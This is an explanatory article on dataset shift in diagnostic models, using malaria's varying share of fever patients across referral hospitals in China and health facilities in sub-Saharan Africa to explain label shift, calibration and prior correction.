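# Dataset shift in diagnostic AI, with fever in referral hospitals and in sub-Saharan Africa as the case

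## What a diagnostic model learns and how its data can shift

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes a patient's findings (symptoms, measurements, test results, images) and returns a probability for one or more diagnoses. Its developers fit it to records of past patients, and it uses the patterns in those records to make predictions. These past patients are the source population, and the patients on whom doctors later use the model are the target population. Dataset shift is any difference between the two populations in how findings and diagnoses occur together.

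Suppose a team trains a model at a Chinese referral hospital, on adults who have had a fever for weeks that their own doctors could not explain. Hardly any of them have malaria. A nurse at a rural health post in Mozambique then enters the findings of a four-year-old who became feverish yesterday. Anyone working there would think of malaria at once, but the model gives it a probability near zero. The program has no bug, and its probabilities may have been accurate at the hospital, but malaria is far more common around the health post. The patients also differ for a reason unrelated to region. The hospital's patients arrived only after other doctors and tests had picked out the easy cases, whereas nobody had examined the child before this visit. Referral creates this difference between any hospital and the clinics that send patients to it, even within one town.

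### From findings to a probability

Write x for the findings and y for the diagnosis. A classifier estimates P(y | x), the probability of the diagnosis given the findings. Bayes' rule breaks that number into its parts:

P(malaria | x) = P(x | malaria) × P(malaria) / P(x)

P(malaria) is the prior, the probability of malaria before considering the findings. In practice, it is usually the frequency of malaria in the population. P(x | malaria) is the share of malaria patients who have these findings. P(x) is the share of all patients who have them, so it also depends on the other causes of fever. Many classifiers fit P(y | x) directly without computing these parts separately, so the fitted numbers depend on the source population's prior.

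An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a certain combination of findings occurs in 60% of malaria patients and 10% of patients with any other fever, both at a hospital and at a health post. At the hospital, 10 of 5,000 patients have malaria, so 6 malaria patients and 499 others have the combination, and the probability of malaria given these findings is 6/505, or 1.2%. At the health post, 100 of 300 patients have malaria, so the counts are 60 and 20, and the probability is 75%. Each figure is correct for its own site, but a model that applies the hospital's figure at the health post underestimates the probability by a factor of about sixty, even though malaria looks the same at both sites.

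### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of findings and diagnosis. There are two ways to factor it:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y)

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use, and sorts its types by which factor of the joint distribution changes.

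Under **covariate shift**, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. For example, one of two health posts in a valley might see more infants because it shares a building with a vaccination clinic. The mix of patients differs, but an infant with given findings has the same chance of malaria at either post.

Under **label shift**, also called prevalence shift or prior shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. The invented hospital and health post above differ only in this way.

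Under **concept shift**, P(y | x) changes, and the strict definition also requires P(x) to stay the same. This would happen if a new virus with malaria-like symptoms replaced some of the malaria cases in a district. The clinic would see the same findings as before, but a smaller share of the patients with those findings would have malaria.

Label shift normally changes P(y | x) as well. In the example, P(y | x) rose from 1.2% to 75%, and P(x) rose from about 10% of patients to 27%. So someone who looks only at P(y | x) could mistake label shift for concept shift, and a method that relies on P(y | x) staying fixed will fail. The exception is when the findings make the diagnosis certain, which they seldom do in fever. The prior then has no effect on P(y | x), and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the assumptions of label shift and covariate shift can both hold in this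 degenerate case.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where both factors of a factorization change. They thought these cases were rarer and considered them impossible to solve. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, judge that such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare. For fever, their view looks safer, since moving from a referral hospital to a village clinic changes both the region and how patients are selected.

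### Why the direction of cause matters

Both factorizations are algebraically valid, but causation gives a reason to prefer one, since the parasite (y) causes the fever (x) and not the other way round. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) uses the term "anticausal" for predicting a cause from its effect. Its example is handwriting, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image from which a program must infer the intended digit. In such problems, P(x | y) describes a mechanism, and there is no reason to expect it to change when y becomes more or less frequent. P(y | x) depends on both the mechanism and the frequency of y.

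Moreno-Torres and colleagues put medical diagnosis in this class. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2023) describes a pneumonia model that works well until flu season begins. Pneumonia cases then surge, so a patient with given symptoms is more likely to have it, but the way pneumonia produces symptoms stays fairly stable. Label shift is therefore often the more natural first assumption when a diagnostic model moves to a new setting.

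It is only a first assumption, because some inputs to a fever model, such as age or recent travel, come before the infection and alter its risk, so they are not effects of malaria. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, point out that the underlying difference between places is the prevalence of a disease's causes, and that the frequency of the disease follows from it.

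Label shift can hold for a full list of diagnoses but fail for the yes-or-no question of malaria, because "not malaria" groups many diseases together. It might mean lymphoma, tuberculosis or an autoimmune disease at the referral hospital, and mostly short viral and chest infections at the health post. Even if each disease looked identical in both places, P(x | not malaria) would differ because the mixture differs. Lasko and colleagues make the general point that when a condition is a union of subtypes, a change in the mix alters a model's performance, sometimes for the better.

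The causal direction also depends on where the label came from. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, propose asking whether editing the input would have changed the label. Retouching the photograph of a mole cannot change a biopsy result, so the disease causes the image. If a dermatologist labelled the mole by looking at the photograph, retouching it could well change the label, so the image causes the label. Fever records contain both kinds of label. A laboratory's parasite count is like the biopsy result, while "malaria" written by a nurse because a child is hot is like the dermatologist's judgement. A model fitted to labels like the nurse's learns the nurse's habits.

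### Shifts in the body, the instrument and the label

Castro and colleagues add a variable that nobody observes directly, z, the true state of the patient's body. They wrote about anatomy and scans, but the idea carries over to fever. If the disease affects the data only through the body, then

P(x | y) = Σ P(x | z) P(z | y), summed over all possible states z.

**Manifestation shift** is a change in P(z | y), meaning that the same disease produces different findings. People who have had malaria many times acquire partial immunity, so an adult in an area of heavy transmission may carry the parasite with a mild fever, while a traveller with a first infection can become gravely ill. Castro and colleagues hold that correcting for this shift requires strong assumptions about its form.

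**Acquisition shift** is a change in P(x | z), meaning that the same patient would yield different data. If one laboratory stains its blood films more darkly than another, the same parasite will differ in colour. Staff can also cause this shift. Butler and colleagues mention the Glasgow coma scale, a bedside score of consciousness that varies with the person who assigns it. They also describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the two hospitals use different monitors. Its developers reweight the training patients to resemble the new ones, but this barely helps, and the remedy is to recalibrate the measurements.

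Manifestation shift and acquisition shift both show up as a change in P(x | y), so records of findings and diagnoses alone are not enough to tell them apart. That also requires knowing how each site took its measurements.

**Annotation shift** occurs when the rules for assigning the same label differ between datasets. *Acute febrile illness in Kenya* reports that people in malaria-endemic parts of Africa generally presume that a fever is malaria, and that tests for other pathogens are often unavailable or not done. One register may therefore use "malaria" for any fever that a clinician treated as malaria, while another may require parasites under the microscope or a positive rapid diagnostic test (RDT), a strip that detects malaria antigens in a drop of blood. Registers that require a positive test may still differ in how they label patients with incidental parasitaemia, who have parasites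 in their blood while something else causes the fever. Lasko and colleagues cite a sepsis model, made by the records company Epic, whose measured performance dropped at least partly because sepsis was defined more carefully in the new data.

Clinical and imaging papers use the names for these shifts inconsistently. Castro and colleagues call a change of scanner acquisition shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) and *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) classify it as covariate shift, and *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) calls it "technology shift". The "population shift" of *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis* (2022) can include changes in disease prevalence. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts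 the arrival of a new pandemic disease as covariate shift. The inconsistency matters because covariate shift in the strict sense means that P(y | x) stays the same, which neither a new scanner nor a new disease guarantees. It is safer to check which distribution a paper holds fixed than to rely on the name it uses.

### How to score a model

Eight invented patients are enough to define the usual measures.

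| Patient | Model's probability of malaria | Has malaria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.8 | yes |
| C | 0.7 | no |
| D | 0.6 | yes |
| E | 0.4 | no |
| F | 0.3 | yes |
| G | 0.2 | no |
| H | 0.1 | no |

A decision threshold is the score above which the model's output triggers an action, here treatment. With a threshold of 0.5, patients A to D get treatment. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 3 of 4. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag, also 3 of 4. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would mean also treating F, who has the disease, and E, who does not. Sensitivity would rise to 4 of 4 and specificity would fall to 2 of 4.

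Discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients with the disease above those without it, whatever the threshold. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The table has 16 such pairs and the model orders 13 correctly, so the AUC is 0.81.

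Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The four highest scores average 0.75, and three of those four patients have malaria. The four lowest average 0.25, and one of those four has it, so at this coarse level the agreement is perfect. Halving every score would leave the ranking and the AUC the same, but the model would predict half as much malaria as there is, and at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag nobody.

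An external validation, which tests the unchanged model on patients from another place or time, can therefore yield a good AUC for a model that would miss every case. This kind of failure is expected under pure label shift. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC depend only on P(x | y), so they stay the same apart from chance. Calibration and positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, get worse.

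### Two kinds of fever patient

Doctors classify a fever as being of unknown origin (FUO) when they have looked for a cause and not found one. In 1961, Petersdorf and Beeson defined FUO as an illness of at least three weeks, with a temperature above 38.3 °C on several occasions and no diagnosis after a week of hospital investigation. *A Rationale for the Use of F18-FDG PET/CT in Fever and Inflammation* explains that the three weeks excluded viral illnesses that clear up by themselves and left time for the tests. In 1991, Durack and Street shortened the investigation to three days in hospital or three outpatient visits, and *Fever of unknown origin in adults* describes their version as still the most widely accepted. Studies in children have used fever durations from 7 to 21 days, according to *Diagnostic value of basic and extended procedures in pediatric fever*.

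No earlier definition explicitly included where the patient lives. *Recommendations for Updating Fever and Inflammation of Unknown Origin* (Wright, Stelmash and colleagues, 2024) reports that an expert panel added travel history, residence and local disease prevalence in 2023. The 23 experts who answered the panel's first questionnaire came from eleven countries, none of them in Africa.

Acute febrile illness is a recent fever in a patient who seeks care, before any work-up. Its limits also vary between studies. *Health facility-based prevalence of typhoid fever, typhus and malaria*, a study in Ethiopia, enrolled patients with 37.5 °C or more within the last seven days and excluded inpatients and chronic fevers. *Review on Scrub Typhus* allows 15 days. In Mozambique, *Epidemiology and Outcomes of Pediatric Fever in a Rural District* includes children under 15 with a measured or reported fever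 who came to a district hospital or one of five health posts. According to *Leptospirosis Incidence at Four Sites in Sub-Saharan Africa and South East Asia*, the FIEBRE study in Africa and South-East Asia excluded anyone who had been in hospital in the previous month, which is nearly the reverse of the entry rule for FUO.

Persistent fever falls between these groups. In *Etiological spectrum of persistent fever in the tropics*, Bottieau, Van Duffel and colleagues (2022) define it as fever that has lasted seven days or more at the first medical evaluation. They expected the mix of causes to differ from that of acute fever, because most self-limiting infections and those that respond to a first course of antibiotics would have resolved by then.

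The entry rule matters a great deal for malaria because, in endemic areas, the first round of FUO tests includes blood smears for it, according to *Acute Adult‐Onset Still Disease Presenting as Fever of Unknown Origin*. A patient with a positive smear gets a diagnosis and never becomes an FUO case. An FUO series could therefore contain little malaria even where the disease is common, so it can't be used to estimate the local frequency of malaria. The few malaria patients who remain are also likely to be atypical, for instance those with too few parasites for the smear to detect.

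Castro and colleagues list hospital admission as a form of selection that depends on the diagnosis, and such selection acts like label shift. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, show that selection based only on the model's inputs leaves P(y | x) unchanged. Referral after a failed work-up fits neither description well, because it depends on the disease, the findings, and test results that the model may never receive.

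### From the spectrum effect to dataset shift

Medical researchers encountered this problem before it had a name in machine learning. Lasko and colleagues trace it to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease. He used local data, and the model failed on data from elsewhere. A decade later, Alvan Feinstein argued that probabilistic diagnosis was fatally flawed because prevalence, accuracy of observation and even definitions varied between sites.

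In 1978 Feinstein and David Ransohoff described what doctors now call the spectrum effect, in which a study with too narrow a range of sick and healthy people can misrepresent how a test performs in practice. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates it with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. The first study compares clear cases from an ear, nose and throat clinic with orthopaedic patients, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. The second, in the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's.

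The prior is 10% in both calculations, so correcting for prevalence would not have closed the gap. P(x | y) had changed, because borderline patients are harder to classify than obvious ones. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence about a third of the time. Both would stay constant under pure label shift, so this finding is the best reason to doubt that assumption whenever patients come from different levels of care.

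The term "dataset shift" came from computer science, with the book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela and others (2009). Dockès and colleagues connect it to spectrum effects, which they treat as one of the ways a medical cohort can fail to represent its target population. They also warn that external validation can miss this problem. If severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere, a dataset that another team collects independently will also underrepresent them, and a model can pass the test for that reason.

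## What causes fever in referral hospitals and in African health facilities

The referral patients in this case come from Chongqing, a large city in south-west China. For *Application of Machine Learning for the Prediction of Etiological Types*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2021) searched the records of seven medical institutions there for patients with classic fever of unknown origin (FUO), to use as training data for a diagnostic model. They found 527 admissions between January 2012 and August 2021. The patients were all at least 14 years old, and two in five were 60 or older. Each met the classic criteria for the fever's duration and temperature and had spent more than a week in hospital. The team excluded pregnant women, people with immune deficiencies and anyone who already had an HIV diagnosis.

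| Cause of fever | Patients | Share | Most common diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infection | 277 | 52.5% | respiratory infection (116), tuberculosis (46), bloodstream infection (30) |
| Non-infectious inflammatory disease | 51 | 9.7% | haemophagocytic syndrome, a severe immune overreaction (12), lupus (9), vasculitis (9) |
| Tumour | 31 | 5.9% | lymphoma (8), lung cancer (6), liver cancer (5) |
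| Other | 14 | 2.7% | thyroid inflammation (9), reaction to a drug (3) |
| No diagnosis at discharge | 154 | 29.2% | |

Only one of the 527 had malaria, so the true share among such patients could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1%.

The diagnoses in this series come from discharge records, and nearly a third of the patients left without a diagnosis, so the table may undercount the diseases that are hardest to identify. Respiratory infections make up 22% of the series, a surprisingly high share for fevers that were supposed to be still unexplained after a week of investigation. Yan and colleagues selected patients by the length of the fever and of the hospital stay, and list no tests that had to be negative first, so some of these patients may have had a pneumonia that was slow to clear.

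### How the work-up removes malaria

The Chongqing team excluded patients with known HIV, but ten of the patients they included turned out to have it. This count covers only infections that were undiagnosed before admission, so it can't be used to estimate how common HIV is in the city.

Early blood smears and rapid diagnostic tests (RDTs) remove malaria from an FUO series in much the same way, even though no rule excludes it by name. In an invented clinic, 1,000 patients have a new fever, 300 from malaria and 700 from other causes. A smear finds 95% of the malaria cases, leaving 15, and 90% of the other fevers clear up or are diagnosed, leaving 70. Malaria's share falls from 30% of the new fevers to 18% of the unexplained ones (15 of 85). A second smear that works as well as the first would leave about one malaria patient among some 70, or roughly 1%. In practice the second smear would probably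 do worse, because a patient with too few parasites for the first may also have too few for the second. Malaria's share falls because tests remove it faster than they remove causes such as tuberculosis and lymphoma, which take longer to diagnose and so accumulate.

The closest real data come from a study of persistent fever by Bottieau and colleagues in Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nepal and Cambodia. The review *Neglected etiologies of prolonged febrile illnesses in tropical and subtropical regions* reports that 154 of the study's 1,922 patients (8%) had malaria, not much more than had tuberculosis (6.7%) or leishmaniasis (6.2%), a parasitic disease spread by sandflies. Many African surveys of acute fever find several times as much malaria. However, malaria is also less common in Nepal and Cambodia than in much of Africa, so the 8% is consistent with the argument but doesn't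 measure the size of the effect.

The Chongqing series can't measure it either. China had very little malaria in those years, so region as well as patient selection pushed the malaria count towards zero, and it is impossible to tell from one case how much each contributed. A classic FUO series from a hospital in a heavily malarial district would help, but some African studies use "FUO" for a different kind of patient.

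The Microbiologist, a news site, describes one such study, of 550 Guineans who developed a persistent fever during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. They had tested negative for Ebola on site, which is a much weaker criterion than a hospital work-up that finds no cause. Researchers later used antibody tests, sequencing and PCR, which detects a pathogen's genetic material, and found at least one pathogen in 275 of the patients. About 12% of both adults and children had malaria parasites together with bacteria that cause sepsis. PCR also detected yellow fever, Lassa or Ebola virus in about 6%, so some patients had Ebola despite their negative test. *The etiology of Ebola virus disease-like illnesses in Ebola virusnegative patients* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that in neighbouring Sierra Leone, 121 of 278 patients (43.5%) with a negative Ebola test were diagnosed with malaria.

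*Field Evaluation of Mobile Molecular Differential Tests in DRC and Nigeria* also describes its subject as fevers of unknown origin (FUO). It reports malaria parasites in 23% of 192 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and in 47% of 88 patients in south-west Nigeria. A share of 47% would be hard to explain if the patients had already had a week of hospital tests. A developer who pooled datasets because they were all labelled "FUO" would be mixing patients whom doctors had failed to diagnose with patients who had had few tests.

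### Febrile patients in Angola and Mozambique

A child in sub-Saharan Africa has about six fevers a year, according to *Integrated fever management*, and most clear up without complications. Facility surveys include only the fevers for which somebody sought care.

Gonçalves, Antunes and colleagues (2026), in *Age‐Related and Seasonal Variation in Malaria and Other Causes of Fever*, enrolled 849 patients aged two months to 94 years in the emergency rooms of two tertiary hospitals in Lubango that serve about seven million people in southern Angola. All had a temperature of at least 37.5 °C or reported a fever in the past 48 hours, and none had spent more than a day in hospital during the previous two weeks. The median fever had lasted four days. Every patient had a blood smear, and 275 (32.4%) had malaria parasites. Lower respiratory infections (19.5%), gastrointestinal infections (16.7%) and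 upper respiratory infections (13.0%) were the next most common causes, and some patients had more than one of these. Doctors identified no specific infection in 89 patients (10.5%). The hospitals could rarely do blood cultures, so the causes other than malaria are less certain.

These are also referral hospitals, yet they see many malaria patients. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that primary care facilities send them the more severe cases, which would help explain why 17.8% of the malaria patients died. Such referrals bring malaria patients into a hospital, whereas an FUO work-up filters them out. The Angolan data offer modest support for the referral explanation, since 36% of patients with malaria had already visited a primary care facility, compared with 33% of those without.

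The evidence from Mozambique is much stronger. *Epidemiology and Outcomes of Pediatric Fever in a Rural District* covers 664,223 outpatient visits and 23,166 hospital admissions of children under 15 in the district of Manhiça from 2004 to 2020. A malaria diagnosis required a confirmatory test, and every admitted child had first come through an outpatient clinic. Malaria accounted for 33.5% of outpatient visits and 49.0% of admissions. These overall figures understate the difference, because the admitted children were younger and younger children had less malaria. Malaria's share rose from 15.6% of outpatients to 35.4% of inpatients among infants, and from 31.7% to 56.1% among children aged one to four. Upper respiratory infections fell from 27.8% of visits to 3.2% of admissions because they rarely require hospital care.

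Referral's effect on how common malaria is depends on why clinics refer patients. Malaria becomes more common at the next level of care if clinics refer patients because they are very ill, and rarer if they refer patients because nobody can explain the fever. A developer who knows only that a dataset comes from "a referral hospital" can't tell which of these happened.

### Variation by place, season, age and year

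Malaria frequencies in Tanzania alone span almost the full range. In *Etiology of Severe Non-malaria Febrile Illness in Northern Tanzania* (2013), Crump, Morrissey and colleagues enrolled 870 children and adults with fever admitted over about a year to two hospitals in Moshi, near Kilimanjaro, where malaria transmission is low. In *Beyond malaria* (2014), D'Acremont and colleagues studied child outpatients. More than half of those children had an acute respiratory infection, mostly viral, according to *Predictive value of clinical and laboratory features for the main febrile diseases*. *Clinical spectrum and management outcomes of acute febrile illness Among children* covers 436 children at five facilities in Mwanza, in the north-west.

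The largest and most recent survey, *Mapping of the country-wide prevalence of non-malarial febrile illnesses* (Mandai, Kisambale and colleagues, 2026), used RDTs to test 18,568 outpatients with suspected malaria at 86 facilities in all 26 regions of mainland Tanzania, and 55.4% were positive.

| Place and time | Patients | Malaria | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moshi (Kilimanjaro), 2007–2008 | Hospital admissions, all ages | 1.6% | Crump and colleagues |
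| Tanzania, published 2014 | Child outpatients | 10% | D'Acremont and colleagues |
| Kilimanjaro region, 2023 | Outpatients with suspected malaria | 14.4% | Mandai and colleagues |
| Mwanza, 2020–2021 | Children at five facilities | 45% | *Clinical spectrum and management outcomes* |
| Mwanza region, 2023 | Outpatients with suspected malaria | 75.2% | Mandai and colleagues |
| Njombe region, 2023 | Outpatients with suspected malaria | 84.6% | Mandai and colleagues |

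The 84.6% in the last row is surprising because the national malaria programme classifies Njombe as a region of very low transmission. The choice of facilities probably explains it. Mandai and colleagues needed sites that could recruit about 100 patients with malaria within three months, and in a region with little malaria only an unusual clinic can do that. They acknowledge that their sites may favour high-transmission areas even within low-transmission regions. Using 84.6% as the prior would therefore be badly wrong at most clinics in Njombe. The choice of facilities may also explain much of the gap between the two Mwanza figures.

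The choice of test may also affect the result. Patients tested with one brand of RDT had almost twice the odds of a negative result as patients tested with another, even after adjustment for age, sex and transmission level. Different areas used different brands, so we can't tell from these data whether the difference comes from the tests or the areas.

Definitions and recruitment also vary between surveys, which makes countries hard to compare. *Diagnosing acute and prevalent HIV-1 infection in young African adults seeking care* lists four surveys, published in 2005 and 2006 with the same first author, that all used the same definition of fever in people over 15. Malaria was present in 25.6% of patients in Côte d'Ivoire, 18.0% in Burkina Faso, 4.2% in Tanzania and 0.9% in Benin. The samples were small (2 of 213 patients in Benin had malaria), but differences this large are unlikely to be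 due to chance. For children, *Causes of fever in Gabonese children* contrasts Tanzania, where a range of other infections had replaced malaria as the most common cause, with Ghana, where malaria was still the main one.

**Season** can matter as much as country. In Lubango, 82 of 501 patients (16.4%) had malaria in September and October 2023, at the start of the rainy season. In May and June 2024, at the start of the dry season, 193 of 348 (55.5%) did. Epidemics in the province occur towards the end of the rains, from January to April, and Gonçalves and colleagues think the higher share in May and June was a lingering effect of that transmission.

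The study's overall figure of 32.4% therefore describes neither period. It is an average weighted by the number of patients the team recruited in each, and equal numbers would have given 36%. The team enrolled no patients during the epidemic months. The two groups also differed in severity: 68% of the patients in May and June were admitted to hospital, compared with 43% in September and October. Malaria explains part of this difference, because three-quarters of the malaria patients needed admission, but more than the frequency of malaria may have changed between the two periods.

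**Age** has a less regular effect. Malaria's share of outpatient visits in Manhiça rose from 6.5% in newborns to 41.7% in children aged 5 to 14. In the Tanzanian survey it was also highest in school-age children, at 65.7%, and lower in adults, at 49.4%. In Lubango it was highest in people aged 15 to 29, at 39.3%, and lowest in children under five, at 26.2%. A model that learned the relation between age and malaria in one of these places would be somewhat wrong in the others.

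**Year** matters because malaria cases can rise or fall quickly. In Manhiça, malaria diagnoses fell markedly over the 17 years, especially among inpatients. Pneumonia and gastrointestinal infections also fell, so malaria's share of fevers may not have fallen as fast as the number of diagnoses. Cases have changed much more suddenly elsewhere. In Botswana, they rose from 290 in 2024 to 2,451 in 2025 (allAfrica, *Botswana Records Sharp Rise in Malaria Cases*, 2026). Over the same period, they fell by 32% in Burkina Faso, to around 7.3 million (allAfrica, *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden*, 2026).

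Neither country is typical of the global trend. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in its 2025 malaria report that there were 282 million cases in 2024, about 9 million more than the year before, and 610,000 deaths. The ICIR's *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000* (2026) puts the African Region's share at 265 million cases, or 94% of the total. A clinic needs to know malaria's share of its own fevers, which can't be calculated from these case counts. But when a country's cases rise more than eightfold in a year, the previous year's training data are already a poor guide.

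### Malaria as the default diagnosis

Clinicians can also misjudge how common a disease is locally. In Moshi, hospital doctors diagnosed malaria in 528 of the 870 patients (60.7%), but Crump and colleagues found that it caused the fever in 14 (1.6%). Even if all 14 were among the 528, fewer than 3% of the malaria diagnoses were correct.

The doctors had also missed most of the infections that the research tests found. Of the 450 patients fully tested for bacterial infections caught from animals, such as leptospirosis or Q fever, 26.2% had one, and 7.9% of 700 patients had chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Doctors had not listed any of these infections as a possible diagnosis for any patient on admission. Half the patients had no diagnosis even after all the research tests. Several of the tests required a second blood sample four to six weeks later, so they could not confirm these infections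 in patients who died or did not return. The team assumed that untested patients had the same infections as tested ones, which may not be true.

Doctors also over-diagnose malaria where it is common, though less extremely. *Etiology and clinical characteristics of pediatric acute fever among hospitalized children* followed 200 children admitted with fever to a hospital in Douala, Cameroon. Doctors presumed malaria in 80.5% of them, and tests found it in 53%. *Prospective study on severe malaria among in-patients at Bombo regional hospital* (Msangeni, Kamugisha and colleagues, 2011) examined 494 patients admitted with a diagnosis of severe malaria in Tanga, north-eastern Tanzania. Of these, 285 (57.7%) had a positive smear.

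The doctors in Douala diagnosed malaria about a third more often than those in Moshi, but malaria was more than thirty times as common among their patients. A presumption of malaria was right about two-thirds of the time in Douala and almost always wrong in Moshi. The comparison involves only two hospitals and different age groups, but it suggests that the doctors' expectations had little to do with how common malaria was locally.

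Since 2010, WHO has recommended testing everyone with suspected malaria before treatment, so "malaria" may mean different things in older and newer records. Doctors still sometimes prescribe antimalarials after a negative test. In Lubango, 37 of the 89 patients without any identified infection received them despite a negative smear, and anyone who used prescriptions as proof of malaria would count all 37 as cases. Relying on smears can miss cases, because about 14% of the Angolan patients with negative smears had taken antimalarials before they arrived, and the drugs may have already cleared malaria in some of them.

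### When the parasite is not the cause

An adult with partial immunity to malaria can carry a few parasites in the blood without feeling ill. If this person catches influenza and goes to a clinic with a fever, an RDT can come back positive because of the parasites, even though influenza caused the fever. Such incidental parasitaemia is most common where transmission is heavy and many people have this immunity. Mandai and colleagues point out that it makes other causes of fever look rarer than they are in such areas, since anyone with a positive RDT counts as a malaria patient.

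*The Merits of Malaria Diagnostics during an Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* covers 1,058 people with suspected Ebola in Liberia. Of these, 259 had the virus alone, 243 had malaria parasites alone and 47 had both, so 15% of the 306 Ebola patients also carried malaria parasites. Malaria may have made some of those 47 patients sicker, but Ebola was enough to explain their illness. A clinician who stopped at the positive malaria test would have missed the Ebola infection.

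No test of one patient can fully settle which infection caused the fever, although a high parasite count makes malaria more likely. For a group of patients there is a way to estimate the malaria-attributable share, the proportion of fevers that malaria actually caused. It requires a comparison with similar people who are well. Write a for the attributable share, f for the proportion of fever patients with parasites and h for the proportion of healthy people with parasites. Assume that every fever due to malaria gives a positive test, and that patients with other fevers carry parasites as often as healthy people do. Then

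f = a + (1 − a) × h

and solving for a gives

a = (f − h) / (1 − h).

If 60% of fever patients and 30% of healthy people have parasites, then a = 0.30/0.70, or 43%. Of every 100 fever patients, 60 test positive, but malaria caused the fever in only 43 of them. The other 17 have parasites but a fever from another cause. Where healthy people rarely carry parasites, as in Moshi, h is close to zero and the correction makes little difference. Crump and colleagues regret not having a healthy comparison group there, but its absence has little effect on their malaria figure.

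For Lubango the correction could be large. Gonçalves and colleagues counted any positive smear as malaria, whatever the number of parasites, and they warn that this may overstate malaria's role. They cite a household survey that found malaria infection in 11.2% of the province's under-fives, compared with 26.2% of the under-fives in their own study. The formula gives an attributable share of 17% from these figures, so about a third of the positive children would have had a fever from something else. This is a rough calculation, because the survey covered a whole province and may have used a different test at a different time of year. The formula also ignores fevers caused by malaria and another infection together. In Lubango, 41 of the 275 malaria patients (14.9%) had another infectious diagnosis.

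The uncertainty about cause also affects any model that uses test results as labels. Such a model learns to predict parasites in the blood, and a correct prediction can still lead a doctor to miss pneumonia or a bloodstream infection.

Healthy controls are expensive to recruit, and many fever surveys have none. For *Multicountry surveillance study of acute febrile disease of unknown cause*, Belarbi, Vietor and colleagues (2025) enrolled 1,455 healthy controls and 6,100 patients in Côte d'Ivoire, Burkina Faso and South Africa between 2018 and 2022. They used the controls to estimate which pathogens were associated with illness. *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, was the leading pathogen in Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire. The virus they detected most often was Epstein-Barr virus, in up to 23% of patients in South Africa. Most people catch it when young and carry it for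 life, so when it is found in a feverish patient it may not be the cause of the fever, and the same is true of a few malaria parasites. The team found no pathogen in 65% of patients.

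## What theory allows to be carried from one population to another

Malaria's share of fever patients ran from 1 in 527 in the Chongqing series to more than half in Lubango in May and June. A model fitted at one of these frequencies can be useful at another only if something it learned stays the same. A hypothetical finding helps to work out what that might be. Suppose that a combination of symptoms is present in 80% of malaria patients (its sensitivity) and absent in 70% of patients with other fevers (its specificity), so 30% of them have it too. The priors in this table are real and come from the surveys of fever.

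| Source of the prior | Prior | Probability of malaria with the finding | Probability without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chongqing, unexplained fever | 1/527 (0.2%) | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Lubango, September–October 2023 | 16.4% | 34% | 5% |
| Lubango, May–June 2024 | 55.5% | 77% | 26% |

In the middle row, malaria accounts for 164 of every 1,000 patients, and 131 of these have the finding. Of the other 836, 251 also have the finding. The probability of malaria given the finding is therefore 131/382, or 34%.

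The finding multiplies the odds of malaria by 80/30, or about 2.7, in every row. This multiplier, the likelihood ratio, depends only on how often patients with and without malaria have the finding, so it carries over when only the frequency of malaria changes. The probability of malaria changes with that frequency, and a patient without the finding in Lubango in May is about fifty times as likely to have malaria as a patient with it in the Chongqing series.

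### Correcting a model for a known prior

Write p for probabilities in the source population and q for those in the target population. Bayes' rule in the target population is

q(y | x) = q(x | y) × q(y) / q(x).

Label shift means that q(x | y) = p(x | y), and Bayes' rule in the source population gives p(x | y) = p(y | x) × p(x) / p(y). Substituting this into the first equation gives

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × q(y)/p(y) × p(x)/q(x).

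The last factor is the same for every diagnosis, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1:

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × q(y)/p(y).

The correction multiplies the model's probability for each diagnosis by the ratio of that diagnosis's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a team fits a model in Lubango in September and October, and it gives a patient with the finding a 34% probability of malaria. For use in May, the weights are 0.555/0.164 = 3.38 for malaria and 0.445/0.836 = 0.53 for other diagnoses. The products are 1.16 and 0.35, so the corrected probability of malaria is 1.16/1.51, or 77%, as in the table.

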